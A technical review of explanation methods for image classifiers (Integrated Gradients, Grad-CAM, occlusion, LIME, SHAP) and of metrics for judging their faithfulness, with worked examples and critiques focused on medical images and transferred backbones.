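The gradient can be zero even for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, a classifier that is already certain of a disease may not respond to a small change in the lesion.

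Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image x′, usually all black, to the image x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂z(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. The attributions always add up to z(x) − z(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise comparing the attributions' total with the actual difference in score and using more steps if the two don't match.

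They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. On one retinal photograph, it highlighted a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, with positive values around the edge of each lesion and negative values inside. They infer that the network focuses on the boundary. The pattern would also fit a network that responds to dark spots on a lighter background.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the pixels. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths from the baseline to the image satisfy the same axioms, except possibly symmetry, which requires interchangeable inputs to receive equal attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because they believed it was the only path that preserves symmetry. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated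 Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

The choice of baseline can also hide part of the image. The factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero wherever the image matches the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels get no attribution. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a map multiplied by pixel values would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier had recognized the ball. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) questions whether any single baseline can suit every input while staying close to the data. After ImageNet normalization, an input of zeros is ImageNet's average color rather than black, so if it is used as the baseline, mid-gray pixels disappear from the map instead.

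### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Write A_k(u, v) for the value of channel k at position (u, v) on a grid of H × W positions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient of the score over each channel, and then use the averages to weight the channels:

α_k = (1/HW) Σ_{u,v} ∂z/∂A_k(u, v)

L(u, v) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(u, v))

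The second formula replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that negative values probably belong to other classes, and found that keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects.

Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image. With ResNet-50 and a 224 × 224 pixel image, each of the map's 49 positions covers 1,024 pixels (32 × 32). This is too coarse for many medical images. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used a set of X-rays of collapsed lungs in which the marked area averaged only 709 pixels at this image size.

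A finer grid may improve localization. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) modified GoogLeNet so that its last grid had 14 × 14 positions instead of 7 × 7. Its localization error on ImageNet, with five guesses per image, fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, while its classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the better localization to the finer grid, although they also changed other layers.

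Vision transformers have no final convolutional layer, so researchers must choose a substitute. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used the patch vectors that enter the last self-attention step. Cedro and Chlebus used a normalization layer after that step. In the standard design, the classifier uses only the class token, so changing a patch vector after the last self-attention step doesn't affect the score. If Cedro and Chlebus's transformers followed this design, it is doubtful how well their maps show which patches mattered.

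### A map that adds up to the score

For networks that end in average pooling and a linear classifier, there is an exact relationship between the map and the score. The score is

z = b + Σ_k w_k (1/HW) Σ_{u,v} A_k(u, v)

Subtracting b, multiplying by HW and changing the order of the sums gives

HW(z − b) = Σ_{u,v} M(u, v), where M(u, v) = Σ_k w_k A_k(u, v)

Zhou and colleagues introduced M, the class activation map. A linear probe on ResNet-50 features has this form, so its weights are enough to draw the map. Zhou and colleagues drew maps for several new sets of photographs by training a linear classifier on the pooled features of their modified GoogLeNet.

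The smallest useful example has a grid of 2 × 2 positions and two channels, with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1.

| Position | A₁ | A₂ | M = A₁ − A₂ | Positive part of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The channels average 1 and 0.5, so z − b = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Multiplying this by the number of positions, 4, gives 2, the sum of M.

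In such a network, the gradient of the score with respect to A_k is w_k/(HW) at every position. Grad-CAM is therefore the positive part of M divided by HW, a constant that doesn't affect how the map looks. It keeps the 4 and sets the −2 to zero. Chapagai and colleagues compared the two calculations on eight chest X-rays, using a DenseNet-121 that started from ImageNet weights. The results differed by at most 0.000015, on maps that peaked at 31.25.

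Hiding the −2 can make two different decisions look the same. A second image with the same A₁ but zeros throughout A₂ has an identical Grad-CAM map, although its z − b is 1 instead of 0.5. If b is −0.75, the first image's score is −0.25 and the second's is 0.25, so a classifier with a cutoff of zero would reject the first and accept the second.

In a more extreme case, Selvaraju and colleagues made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog and a cat, after which the network VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probability of "boxer", the correct breed of dog, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness, but someone who saw only the map could not tell that the network now gave "boxer" almost no probability.

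Chapagai and colleagues point out that the full map shows where the evidence in the score is located, so it isn't an independent check on the decision. The map does add information, because moving the 4 to another position would change the map but not the score. But the location may not reveal an error. In their X-rays, the evidence behind a confident false positive was in the chest, just as it was for a true positive.

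### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion covers one region R at a time and measures the drop in the score:

O(R) = z(x) − z(x with R covered)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a gray square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not its ball, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to text, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so a feature can respond strongly without much effect on the prediction.

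Hiding part of an image with a gray square is riskier when the image is an X-ray. Over a dark, healthy lung, the square may resemble the opaque patches that indicate pneumonia, which could raise the pneumonia score. The size of the square also matters. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues use a 10 × 10 pixel window in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. On a Fashion-MNIST picture enlarged to 224 × 224, this would hide little more than one original pixel, which may be too little to change the prediction.

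LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels and hides random combinations of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score based on which patches are visible, and uses each patch's weight as its attribution. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies per image.

SHAP is based on Shapley values, a way of dividing a payoff among cooperating players. It switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each input's changes over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with Integrated Gradients on a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. They say the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

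An image has far too many possible orders to try them all, so practical versions use samples. The version Chapagai and colleagues used averages gradients taken between the image and 50 real X-rays. Because these X-rays all serve as baselines, a black pixel can still get an attribution if the same place is brighter in some of them.

### When the backbone can't tell two images apart

Suppose two images differ in a way that matters for the diagnosis, but the backbone gives them the same feature vector. Any classifier that uses only this vector must give both images the same score, and any explanation calculated from the vector must also be the same. Their pixel gradients could still differ, but the predictions are identical, so the gradients couldn't explain a difference between them.

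Zeiler and Fergus found that enlarging or shrinking a photograph changed the features near the top of their network much less than those in the first layer. This stability helps with photographs, where a dog may be near or far away. But on microscope slides, an unusually large cell nucleus can be a sign of cancer. If a backbone ignored size completely, a cell with an enlarged nucleus might get the same features as a normal cell, and a prototype explanation would retrieve the same stored examples for both.

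Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They found that several atoms had identical attributions even though their neighbors were different. These attributions were correct, because the network's architecture made those atoms contribute identically to the prediction.

The remedy is fine-tuning or another backbone, or larger images if shrinking removed the detail. A different explanation method won't help.

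### When the classifier uses a shortcut

Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from a search engine. The classifier was 82% accurate in testing. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

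The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set without changing its size. After retraining, the classifier was 90% accurate on a more balanced test set. This supports the idea that the original classifier relied on gender. It doesn't confirm that hair and faces were the cues it used, because rebalancing would weaken any cue linked to gender.

Here the features and the map worked as intended, and the problem came from the training data. A map that highlighted stethoscopes would have hidden the problem without fixing it.

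### When the method misreports the model

Fashion-MNIST shows clothes as light shapes on black, so a classifier might recognize trousers by the black gap between the legs. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would give that gap no attribution, so the map would highlight only the fabric. A different baseline could make the gap visible on the map without any change to the backbone or training data. Filling the gap with light pixels would test whether the classifier relies on it.

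Sundararajan and colleagues say their axioms rule out errors that come from the method itself. In this example, Integrated Gradients satisfies all the axioms and correctly divides the difference in score between the picture and a black image. But the map still misleads a person who takes it as a list of everything that matters.

Methods also disagree in practice. On 2,510 photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps of the same network and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the image regions. They treat this as evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful because an older method, guided backpropagation, reached only 0.168, but 0.254 is still weak agreement. Kowsar and colleagues cite earlier tests in which several methods produced similar maps even after the network's weights were replaced with random ones, so those maps may have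 depended more on the image than on what the network had learned.

A bright spot on a metal token in the corner of an X-ray could mean that the classifier uses the token or that the explanation method is wrong. Removing the token and measuring the classifier's score again helps to distinguish the two. If the score changes a lot, the classifier probably uses the token, and the training data need attention. If it doesn't change, the map may be wrong, but the classifier could also identify the hospital from other cues. Sundararajan and colleagues add that an edited image may be unlike anything in the training data, which can itself change the score.

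### When the description no longer fits

Zeiler and Fergus describe each feature by the nine photograph patches that activate it most. For one feature in a late layer, the patches seemed to have little in common. When they reconstructed the pattern that caused each response, they found that the feature responded to grass in the background. So even on photographs, example images can give the wrong idea of what a feature detects.

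If a feature named "grass" from photographs responded to fine parallel fibers on a tissue slide, an explanation that kept the name would be absurd. The classifier might be right to use the feature, and the heat map might mark the right place, but the name would be wrong. To correct it, a pathologist can examine the tissue patches that activate the feature most and identify what they have in common. This requires no retraining or new attribution method. The error is easy to miss in a heat map, which has no words to check, but it matters a great deal for concept and prototype explanations, which depend on names and stored examples.

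## How can explanation quality be measured separately from accuracy?

No single number fully measures the quality of an explanation. Common measures test how the prediction changes when parts of the image are removed, how stable the explanation map is, whether it matches a region that people marked, or whether it depends on what the network learned. Some of these scores also change with the model's confidence or accuracy, even when the maps are equally good. A fair comparison of two backbones has to account for this and for the score a useless map would get.

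### Deletion and insertion

If a map is faithful, removing its highest-ranked pixels should quickly weaken the prediction. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into a score called the deletion area. Let p be the probability that the network gives its predicted class. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko's *Supplementary material for "RISE"* lists the steps:

1. Record p for the original image.
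2. Set the N highest-ranked remaining pixels to zero and record p again.
3. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot p against the share of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

With n equal steps, where p₀ belongs to the original image and p_i to the image after step i, the area is

D = (1/n) Σ_{i=1}^{n} (p_{i−1} + p_i)/2

A low area under the deletion curve is good. Insertion works in reverse, starting from a blurred copy of the image and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred copy over a plain canvas because the classifier might label an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon. They don't use blurring for deletion, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

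A closely related score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the output:

AOPC = (1/n) Σ_{i=1}^{n} (p₀ − p_i)

To measure comprehensiveness, researchers remove the highest-ranked parts first, and a high value is good. To measure sufficiency, they remove the lowest-ranked parts first, and a low value is good.

All these scores depend on altered images unlike those the network was trained on, so p may drop simply because the image looks unnatural. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image and insertion starts far from it. But this advantage applies only to the first steps, and the deletion score is the area under the whole curve.

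The scores are also a poor measure of whether a map highlights too much. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two maps of the same synthetic image. One highlighted about 25% of the pixels and the other about 89%, and the model could classify the image correctly from the highlighted pixels in either map. Both had a deletion area of 0.118, and their insertion areas were nearly equal (0.981 and 0.986). The researchers propose a score that subtracts the share of the image highlighted, which gives the first map 0.617 and the second −0.019. But this penalty would also lower the score of a faithful map when the model really uses most of the image, as it may when a disease is spread throughout a lung.

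### Infidelity and maximum sensitivity

Infidelity treats the attribution map as a set of forecasts. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, subtract a random change I from the image x, use the map M to forecast the change in the output, and average the squared error:

INFD = E_I [ (I·M − (p(x) − p(x − I)))² ]

The term I·M is the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its attribution. If the drop predicted from the map is 0.5 and the actual drop is 0.3, the squared error is 0.04. Lower infidelity is better, although some papers reverse the scale. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), for example, negates the score so that higher means more faithful.

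Which explanation method has the lowest infidelity depends largely on which changes the researcher makes to the image. Yeh and colleagues prove that if each change is a tiny shift in one pixel, the plain gradient has the lowest possible infidelity. If each change sets one pixel to zero, the best map is a form of occlusion. A particular random choice of pixel groups leads to Shapley values. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing whole squares, because the neighbors of an isolated missing pixel still contain most of its information.

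Infidelity also requires attributions in the right units. Kowsar and colleagues rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before they compute any metric. The rescaling doesn't affect deletion, which uses only the order of the pixels, but it changes the forecasts used to compute infidelity. A negative attribution can become positive, and the size of the forecast is no longer related to the size of the output.

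Maximum sensitivity measures explanation stability. It is the largest change in the map when the image moves by no more than a small distance r:

SENS = max_{‖y − x‖ ≤ r} ‖M(y) − M(x)‖

A lower sensitivity score is better, but a map that is identical for every image gets a perfect score of zero. Yeh and colleagues point this out and use sensitivity together with infidelity. They found that a moderate amount of smoothing usually improved both scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes from this work that the tension is between describing the model at one image and describing its average behavior around that image, and that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed.

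Researchers estimate the maximum by trying random nearby images, so they can miss the worst case. The formula also doesn't account for whether the prediction stayed the same. If a small change in the image makes the network switch from one cue to another, a faithful map has to change too, which worsens its stability score.

### Agreement with a marked region

Localization scores compare the map with a region that people have marked, such as a tumor. They mainly measure plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes a car partly by the road. A faithful map would highlight some of the road, which would lower its score.

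The simplest localization score is the pointing game. It counts a hit when the single highest-scoring pixel lies inside the marked region:

Pointing game accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The rest of the map has no effect on this score. Intersection over union (IoU) uses more of the map, but first requires a threshold that turns the map into a highlighted area A. For a marked region G,

IoU = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|

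IoU is highest when the highlighted area fills the whole region, even though a classifier may need only part of it, such as a dog's face.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced Relevance Rank Accuracy (RRA) to avoid this problem. If the marked region has K pixels, let P_K be the K highest-scoring pixels in the map. Then

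RRA = |P_K ∩ G| / K

The score needs no threshold, because the size of the region determines K, the number of top-ranked pixels that count. It does not reflect how much the attributions differ in size, or any pixels ranked below the top K.

Arras and colleagues scored how well explanation maps highlight the relevant objects in artificial scenes of 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain gray surface. The network answers questions about each scene, such as the color of an object, and the program that generates the questions also records which objects matter. Because the background contains no clues, a faithful map should highlight those objects. On real images, nobody can rule out that the network uses the background, so the same score is weaker evidence of faithfulness.

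### The score of a random map

A random map does not get an RRA of zero. Suppose the image has N pixels, of which K are in the marked region, and the map ranks all pixels in random order. Each of the K highest-ranked pixels then has a chance of K/N of lying in the region, so the expected number inside is K × K/N. Dividing by K gives

E[RRA] = K/N

The chance level is the share of the image that the marked area covers. It differs widely across the three datasets that Cedro and Chlebus use. The marked areas cover on average 1.4% of the image in X-rays of collapsed lungs, 18.1% in X-rays of COVID-19 and 29.7% in photographs of pets. A score of 0.03 on the collapsed lungs is therefore about twice the chance level, while a score of 0.30 on the pets is no better than chance.

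A map can score better than chance and still be poor. The average region in the collapsed-lung images covers 709 of the 50,176 pixels. A random map would have about 10 of its top 709 pixels inside the region, while a map with a score of 0.03 would have about 21 inside and 688 outside.

One possible correction for the chance level, K/N, is (RRA − K/N)/(1 − K/N), which makes chance 0 and a perfect map 1. This changes the raw score of 0.03 on the collapsed lungs to 0.016, and the raw score of 0.30 on the pets to 0.004. Dividing the raw scores by chance instead gives 2.1 for the collapsed lungs and 1.0 for the pets, which makes the X-ray result look much more impressive. Neither correction is obviously right, so a paper should report both the raw score and the chance level.

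Random maps are also an easy baseline to beat. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the center of the image does well in the pointing game on ordinary photographs. In medical images, where the same organ appears in roughly the same place, a stronger baseline would be the average of the marked regions in the training set, used unchanged for every test image. If a method can't beat this fixed map, its score isn't evidence that it responds to the individual patient.

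### Retraining and randomizing the network

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with the strangeness of altered images by training a new network on them. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces the most important pixels in every training image with the average color, retrains, and measures accuracy. A second network, trained after the removal of random pixels, serves as the baseline. If t is the share of pixels removed, the result is

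ROAR(t) = accuracy after random removal − accuracy after removal by the map

A large difference is good. Hooker and colleagues, who devised the test, found that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings.

However, the network retrained for ROAR may rely on different cues from the original. Suppose a pneumonia classifier identifies the hospital by a metal token, and a faithful map highlights the token. Once the token is removed, the retrained network could identify the hospital by something else in the image and remain just as accurate, which would make the faithful map look useless. Singh and colleagues add that ROAR takes a lot of computation and gives a score only for a whole dataset, so it can't assess a single explanation.

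Its successor, ROAD, keeps the original network instead of retraining it. ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbors, which keeps the altered image closer to the network's training data. The score is again the change in accuracy or confidence as more pixels are removed. It still depends on how realistic the filling is, since a filled-in patch of lung may look like healthy tissue, disease, or neither.

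The model-randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues changes the network and leaves the image alone. The researcher replaces trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Cedro and Chlebus reset ten randomly chosen layers and calculate

Change = 1 − |corr(M, M′)|

where M is the original map and M′ the new one. Higher is better. A correlation of −1 counts as no change at all, because of the absolute value, although it means that the two maps are exact opposites.

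This test can rule a method out but can't show that its maps are right. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would get a nearly perfect score, because two sets of noise are almost uncorrelated.

### How confidence changes the score

Suppose researchers have explanation maps from two models for the same image, and they delete the image's pixels in two equal steps. Model A's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1, and model B's falls from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.1. For both models, each step accounts for half of the total drop. These results give no reason to call either map more faithful, but most scores rate one above the other.

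| Score | Model A | Model B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.30 | B |
| AOPC (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |
| Deletion area after dividing by the starting confidence | 0.56 | 0.60 | A |
| Deletion area after rescaling from 1 to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

The deletion area favors the less confident model because its whole curve is lower, while AOPC favors the more confident model because its confidence can drop further. The two scores would nearly always agree on which of two maps is better if both maps were for the same image and model. They conflict mainly when the maps come from different models, which is the comparison needed to decide which backbone has better explanations.

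The last row uses the rescaled values (p_i − p_n)/(p₀ − p_n), which always start at 1 and end at 0. This formula is unreliable if the confidence for the blank image is close to the confidence for the original, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Rescaling also doesn't remove every effect of confidence. Suppose a two-class classifier's score, before conversion to a probability, falls from 4 to 2 to 0 as pixels are deleted. The probabilities are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50, and the rescaled deletion area is 0.65. Halving all the scores makes the model less confident without changing any decision, but the rescaled area falls to 0.55. Rescaling the scores instead of the probabilities gives 0.50 in both cases, so it's safer to record scores than probabilities when deleting pixels.

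Infidelity and maximum sensitivity share the weakness that they depend on the scale of a model's outputs and attributions. Halving them all reduces infidelity to a quarter of its value and maximum sensitivity to half. A model that gives every image the same output has gradients of zero, so its gradient attributions have a perfect score on both measures.

### Published normalizations

The performance information curve (PIC), one of the scores that Kowsar and colleagues use, restores an image in steps from a blurred copy and divides the model's confidence at each step by its confidence on the original image. This division, which corresponds to the third row of the table, fixes the curve's value at the original image but not at the blurred copy. A related score, AIC, measures whether the restored image gets the correct label. It depends directly on accuracy, because a model that often misclassifies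 the original image will usually misclassify the restored one. Kowsar and colleagues list both scores under localization, although neither uses a marked region.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that equal confidence is not enough for a fair comparison. They consider two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

- Model 1: 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- Model 2: 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

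Both outputs start at 1 and fall to 0 when all the inputs are gone, so rescaling changes nothing. The weights are perfect attributions for both models, yet the models score differently. Removing the inputs in order of importance lowers model 1's output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75, and model 2's by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. Model 2 scores better only because it depends on fewer inputs. A transferred model that uses a small shortcut could have the same advantage over one that uses the whole lung.

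Their solution is to find the highest and lowest AOPC that any order of removal could give for the same model and image:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

After normalization, perfect attributions score 1 for both linear models. Edin and colleagues tested the normalization on twelve language models. It often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods within one model. On one set of news articles, the rank correlation between the original and normalized comprehensiveness scores was 0.90 for methods and 0.25 for models. The researchers recommend normalizing even when two models differ only in their random seed.

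Trying every order is impractical for a real image, so Edin and colleagues use an approximate search that keeps the best B partial orders at each step. With N parts, this takes about BN² runs of the network, or roughly 192,000 for an image of 196 patches with B = 5, compared with 196 for ordinary AOPC. Grouping the patches into larger blocks would reduce the number of runs but make the test less detailed. The experiments were on text, and one of the five datasets needed B = 1,000, so it is uncertain how well the search would work on images.

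Some research on distribution shift also uses normalized scores. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use normalized comprehensiveness and AOPC to evaluate explanations of language models on unfamiliar data.

### A study that separates accuracy from explanation quality

If a backbone pretrained on radiology images is more accurate on chest X-rays than one pretrained on photographs, a plain comparison of their explanations can't separate the effect of pretraining on explanation quality from its effect on accuracy. The grayscale experiment of Haynes and colleagues had this problem, because accuracy and localization improved together.

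The team should use the same architecture for both backbones, so that the maps have equally fine grids, and save each network at many points during fine-tuning. It can then compare pairs of networks with nearly equal accuracy on a validation set, although the more accurate backbone may have to stop early and could be undertrained. Plotting explanation quality against accuracy for all the saved networks would show whether the result depends on the stopping point. If one backbone has better maps at every level of accuracy, a difference in accuracy can't explain it.

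Backbones with the same accuracy can differ in confidence, so the team still needs a normalized score. It should also say which class each map explains. The choice matters only for wrong predictions, where the true class often has a low probability from the start. If the team used the true class and its probability was 0.1, the deletion area would probably be tiny, and even a poor map would look excellent. The less accurate backbone would then get a better average because it made more mistakes. Using the predicted class avoids this, and reporting right and wrong predictions separately would reveal any remaining difference.

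Every table should include a random map tested in the same way. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show why with a classifier of breast scans. When they deleted patches by painting them black, a random map had a deletion area of 0.355 and Grad-CAM had 0.347. When they removed the patches from the transformer's attention calculations, the figures were 0.512 and 0.336. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed, but its advantage over the random map grew from 0.008 to 0.176. The random map should also be about as smooth as the real one, since removing a solid block of pixels affects a network differently from removing scattered dots.

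The explanation maps of a network with random weights provide another baseline, showing how much of a localization score comes from the architecture and the edges in the image. For transferred models, researchers could also restore the backbone to its pretrained weights and keep the new classifier. If the map barely changes, fine-tuning the backbone had little effect on the explanation.

Finally, the team has to train each model several times. Cedro and Chlebus used three random seeds and explained 200 images per seed, which gave them 600 maps for each kind of model. Their statistical tests compare these sets of maps, but each set comes from only three networks. Such a test can find a difference that would disappear with new seeds. It would be better to compare one average per network. With three networks on each side, a two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 0.1, even if every network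 in one group scores higher than every network in the other. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least four on each side.

### Should wrong predictions count?

Kowsar and colleagues score explanations only for correct predictions, and only from models with an AUROC of at least 0.80 on the dataset. They argue that an explanation of a nearly random prediction means little, and that people will use a model's explanations only where its predictions are reliable. This argument is strongest for localization scores, because a faithful map need not highlight a tumor that the network missed. A low score would then be due to the network's mistake.

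Poolpol and colleagues, by contrast, evaluated the explanations of a breast-scan classifier that was only 57% accurate across three classes. They did so because faithfulness is about whether an explanation reflects the model as it is, not how well the model does the task. A map can correctly show that a wrong prediction came from a metal token. Users arguably need such a map more than one for a correct prediction, since it could help them notice the mistake.

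Filtering out misclassified images also means that different models' explanations are judged on different images. If one backbone classifies 90 of 100 X-rays correctly and another only 60, the weaker one's set is probably easier, with larger lesions and clearer edges. Using only the images that both classify correctly can partly correct for this, though these will also be easier than average.

Faithfulness scores are better computed over every prediction, using explanations of the predicted class. For localization scores, the main result should cover correct predictions, with wrong ones reported in a separate column. Requiring a minimum AUROC is harder to defend in research on transfer, because it removes the datasets on which the pretrained features worked worst, and those would show what happens to explanations when transfer fails.

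## Do explanation methods and their tests still work outside natural photographs?

Rankings of explanation methods on photographs don't reliably predict their rankings on other kinds of image. In a 2026 benchmark, Grad-CAM ranked first of 11 methods for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and last on CT scans. Some of that drop comes from the tests, whose scores barely differ between good and bad explanation maps on some medical images. The results of tests that delete pixels also depend on what replaces those pixels, and a replacement that is neutral in one kind of image can look like a disease in another.

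### Eleven methods on photographs and medical images

Kowsar and colleagues applied 11 attribution methods to three networks: ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP's image encoder. The test images were 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardized medical images. Three of the datasets contain CT scans, three contain microscope images of cells or tissue, two contain images of eyes, one contains images of skin lesions, and one contains breast ultrasounds.

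The methods include plain input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion. Guided backpropagation also computes gradients, but discards negative values on the way back through the network. The other five are variants of Integrated Gradients. One averages its maps over noisy copies of the image, and Blur IG starts from a blurred copy instead of a blank image. Guided IG chooses its path based on gradient size, and IG-IDGI removes the part of each gradient that it treats as noise. Random Direction IG follows random directions and serves as a lower bound.

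The researchers ranked the methods from 1 to 11 on six measures: insertion, deletion, infidelity, maximum sensitivity, and the two restoration curves PIC and AIC. They then averaged the six ranks. A method no better or worse than the rest would average 6. The table gives Grad-CAM's average rank for each network and the best method for that kind of image.

| Images | ResNet-50: Grad-CAM | ResNet-50: best | ViT-Base: Grad-CAM | ViT-Base: best | CLIP: Grad-CAM | CLIP: best |
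|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.67 | Grad-CAM | 2.17 | Grad-CAM | 6.17 | SmoothGrad (2.83) |
| CT | 7.78 | Plain gradient, Blur IG (4.83) | 4.00 | Grad-CAM | 4.22 | Grad-CAM |
| Eyes | 4.42 | SmoothGrad (2.33) | 2.67 | Grad-CAM | 4.92 | Integrated Gradients (4.08) |
| Microscopy | 4.72 | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad (4.17) | 3.06 | Grad-CAM | 4.94 | Occlusion (4.44) |
| Skin | 5.50 | Guided backpropagation (4.17) | 4.33 | Guided backpropagation (3.83) | 3.67 | Occlusion (2.83) |
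| Ultrasound | 4.83 | Plain gradient (3.83) | 5.33 | Noise-averaged Integrated Gradients (3.67) | 5.33 | Occlusion (4.00) |

Grad-CAM did worse on CT scans only with ResNet-50. With ViT-Base and CLIP, it was the best method on the same scans. SmoothGrad ranked first overall for ResNet-50 but near the bottom for ViT-Base, so changing the network can matter as much as changing the images.

Kowsar and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM works well on transformers because self-attention has already combined information from the whole image, whereas ResNet-50's last layer is more local. They didn't test this. They also argue that CLIP and ViT-Base share an architecture, so the difference between them must come partly from training. But their supplementary material lists an ImageNet version of ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, while CLIP has 32-pixel patches. ViT-Base therefore divides a photograph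 into 196 patches and CLIP into 49, which could also affect the maps.

### How far did Grad-CAM fall?

The supplementary tables give the scores behind the average ranks, but some average ranks differ from those in the summary. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM's average rank is 4.50 in the supplementary tables and 2.67 in the summary. For CLIP on ImageNet, the top method also differs. SmoothGrad ranks first in the summary with an average of 2.83, but in the supplementary tables it averages 5.50 and IG-IDGI ranks first with 3.33.

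In the detailed tables, Grad-CAM still does worse on CT scans than on photographs. These are its ranks for ResNet-50, calculated from the scores. The three CT datasets show the body sliced in different directions.

| Measure | ImageNet | CT, axial | CT, coronal | CT, sagittal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| Deletion | 11 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| PIC | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| AIC | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
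| Infidelity | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 4.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 7.33 |

Even on ImageNet, Grad-CAM was the best method by insertion and the worst by deletion. It did well on average because it was also first on PIC and AIC. But these two measures have identical values in the tables, to three decimal places, so the average counts the same numbers twice. The match is surprising because PIC tracks the network's confidence and AIC tracks whether its label is correct. Perhaps the same result was entered for both by mistake.

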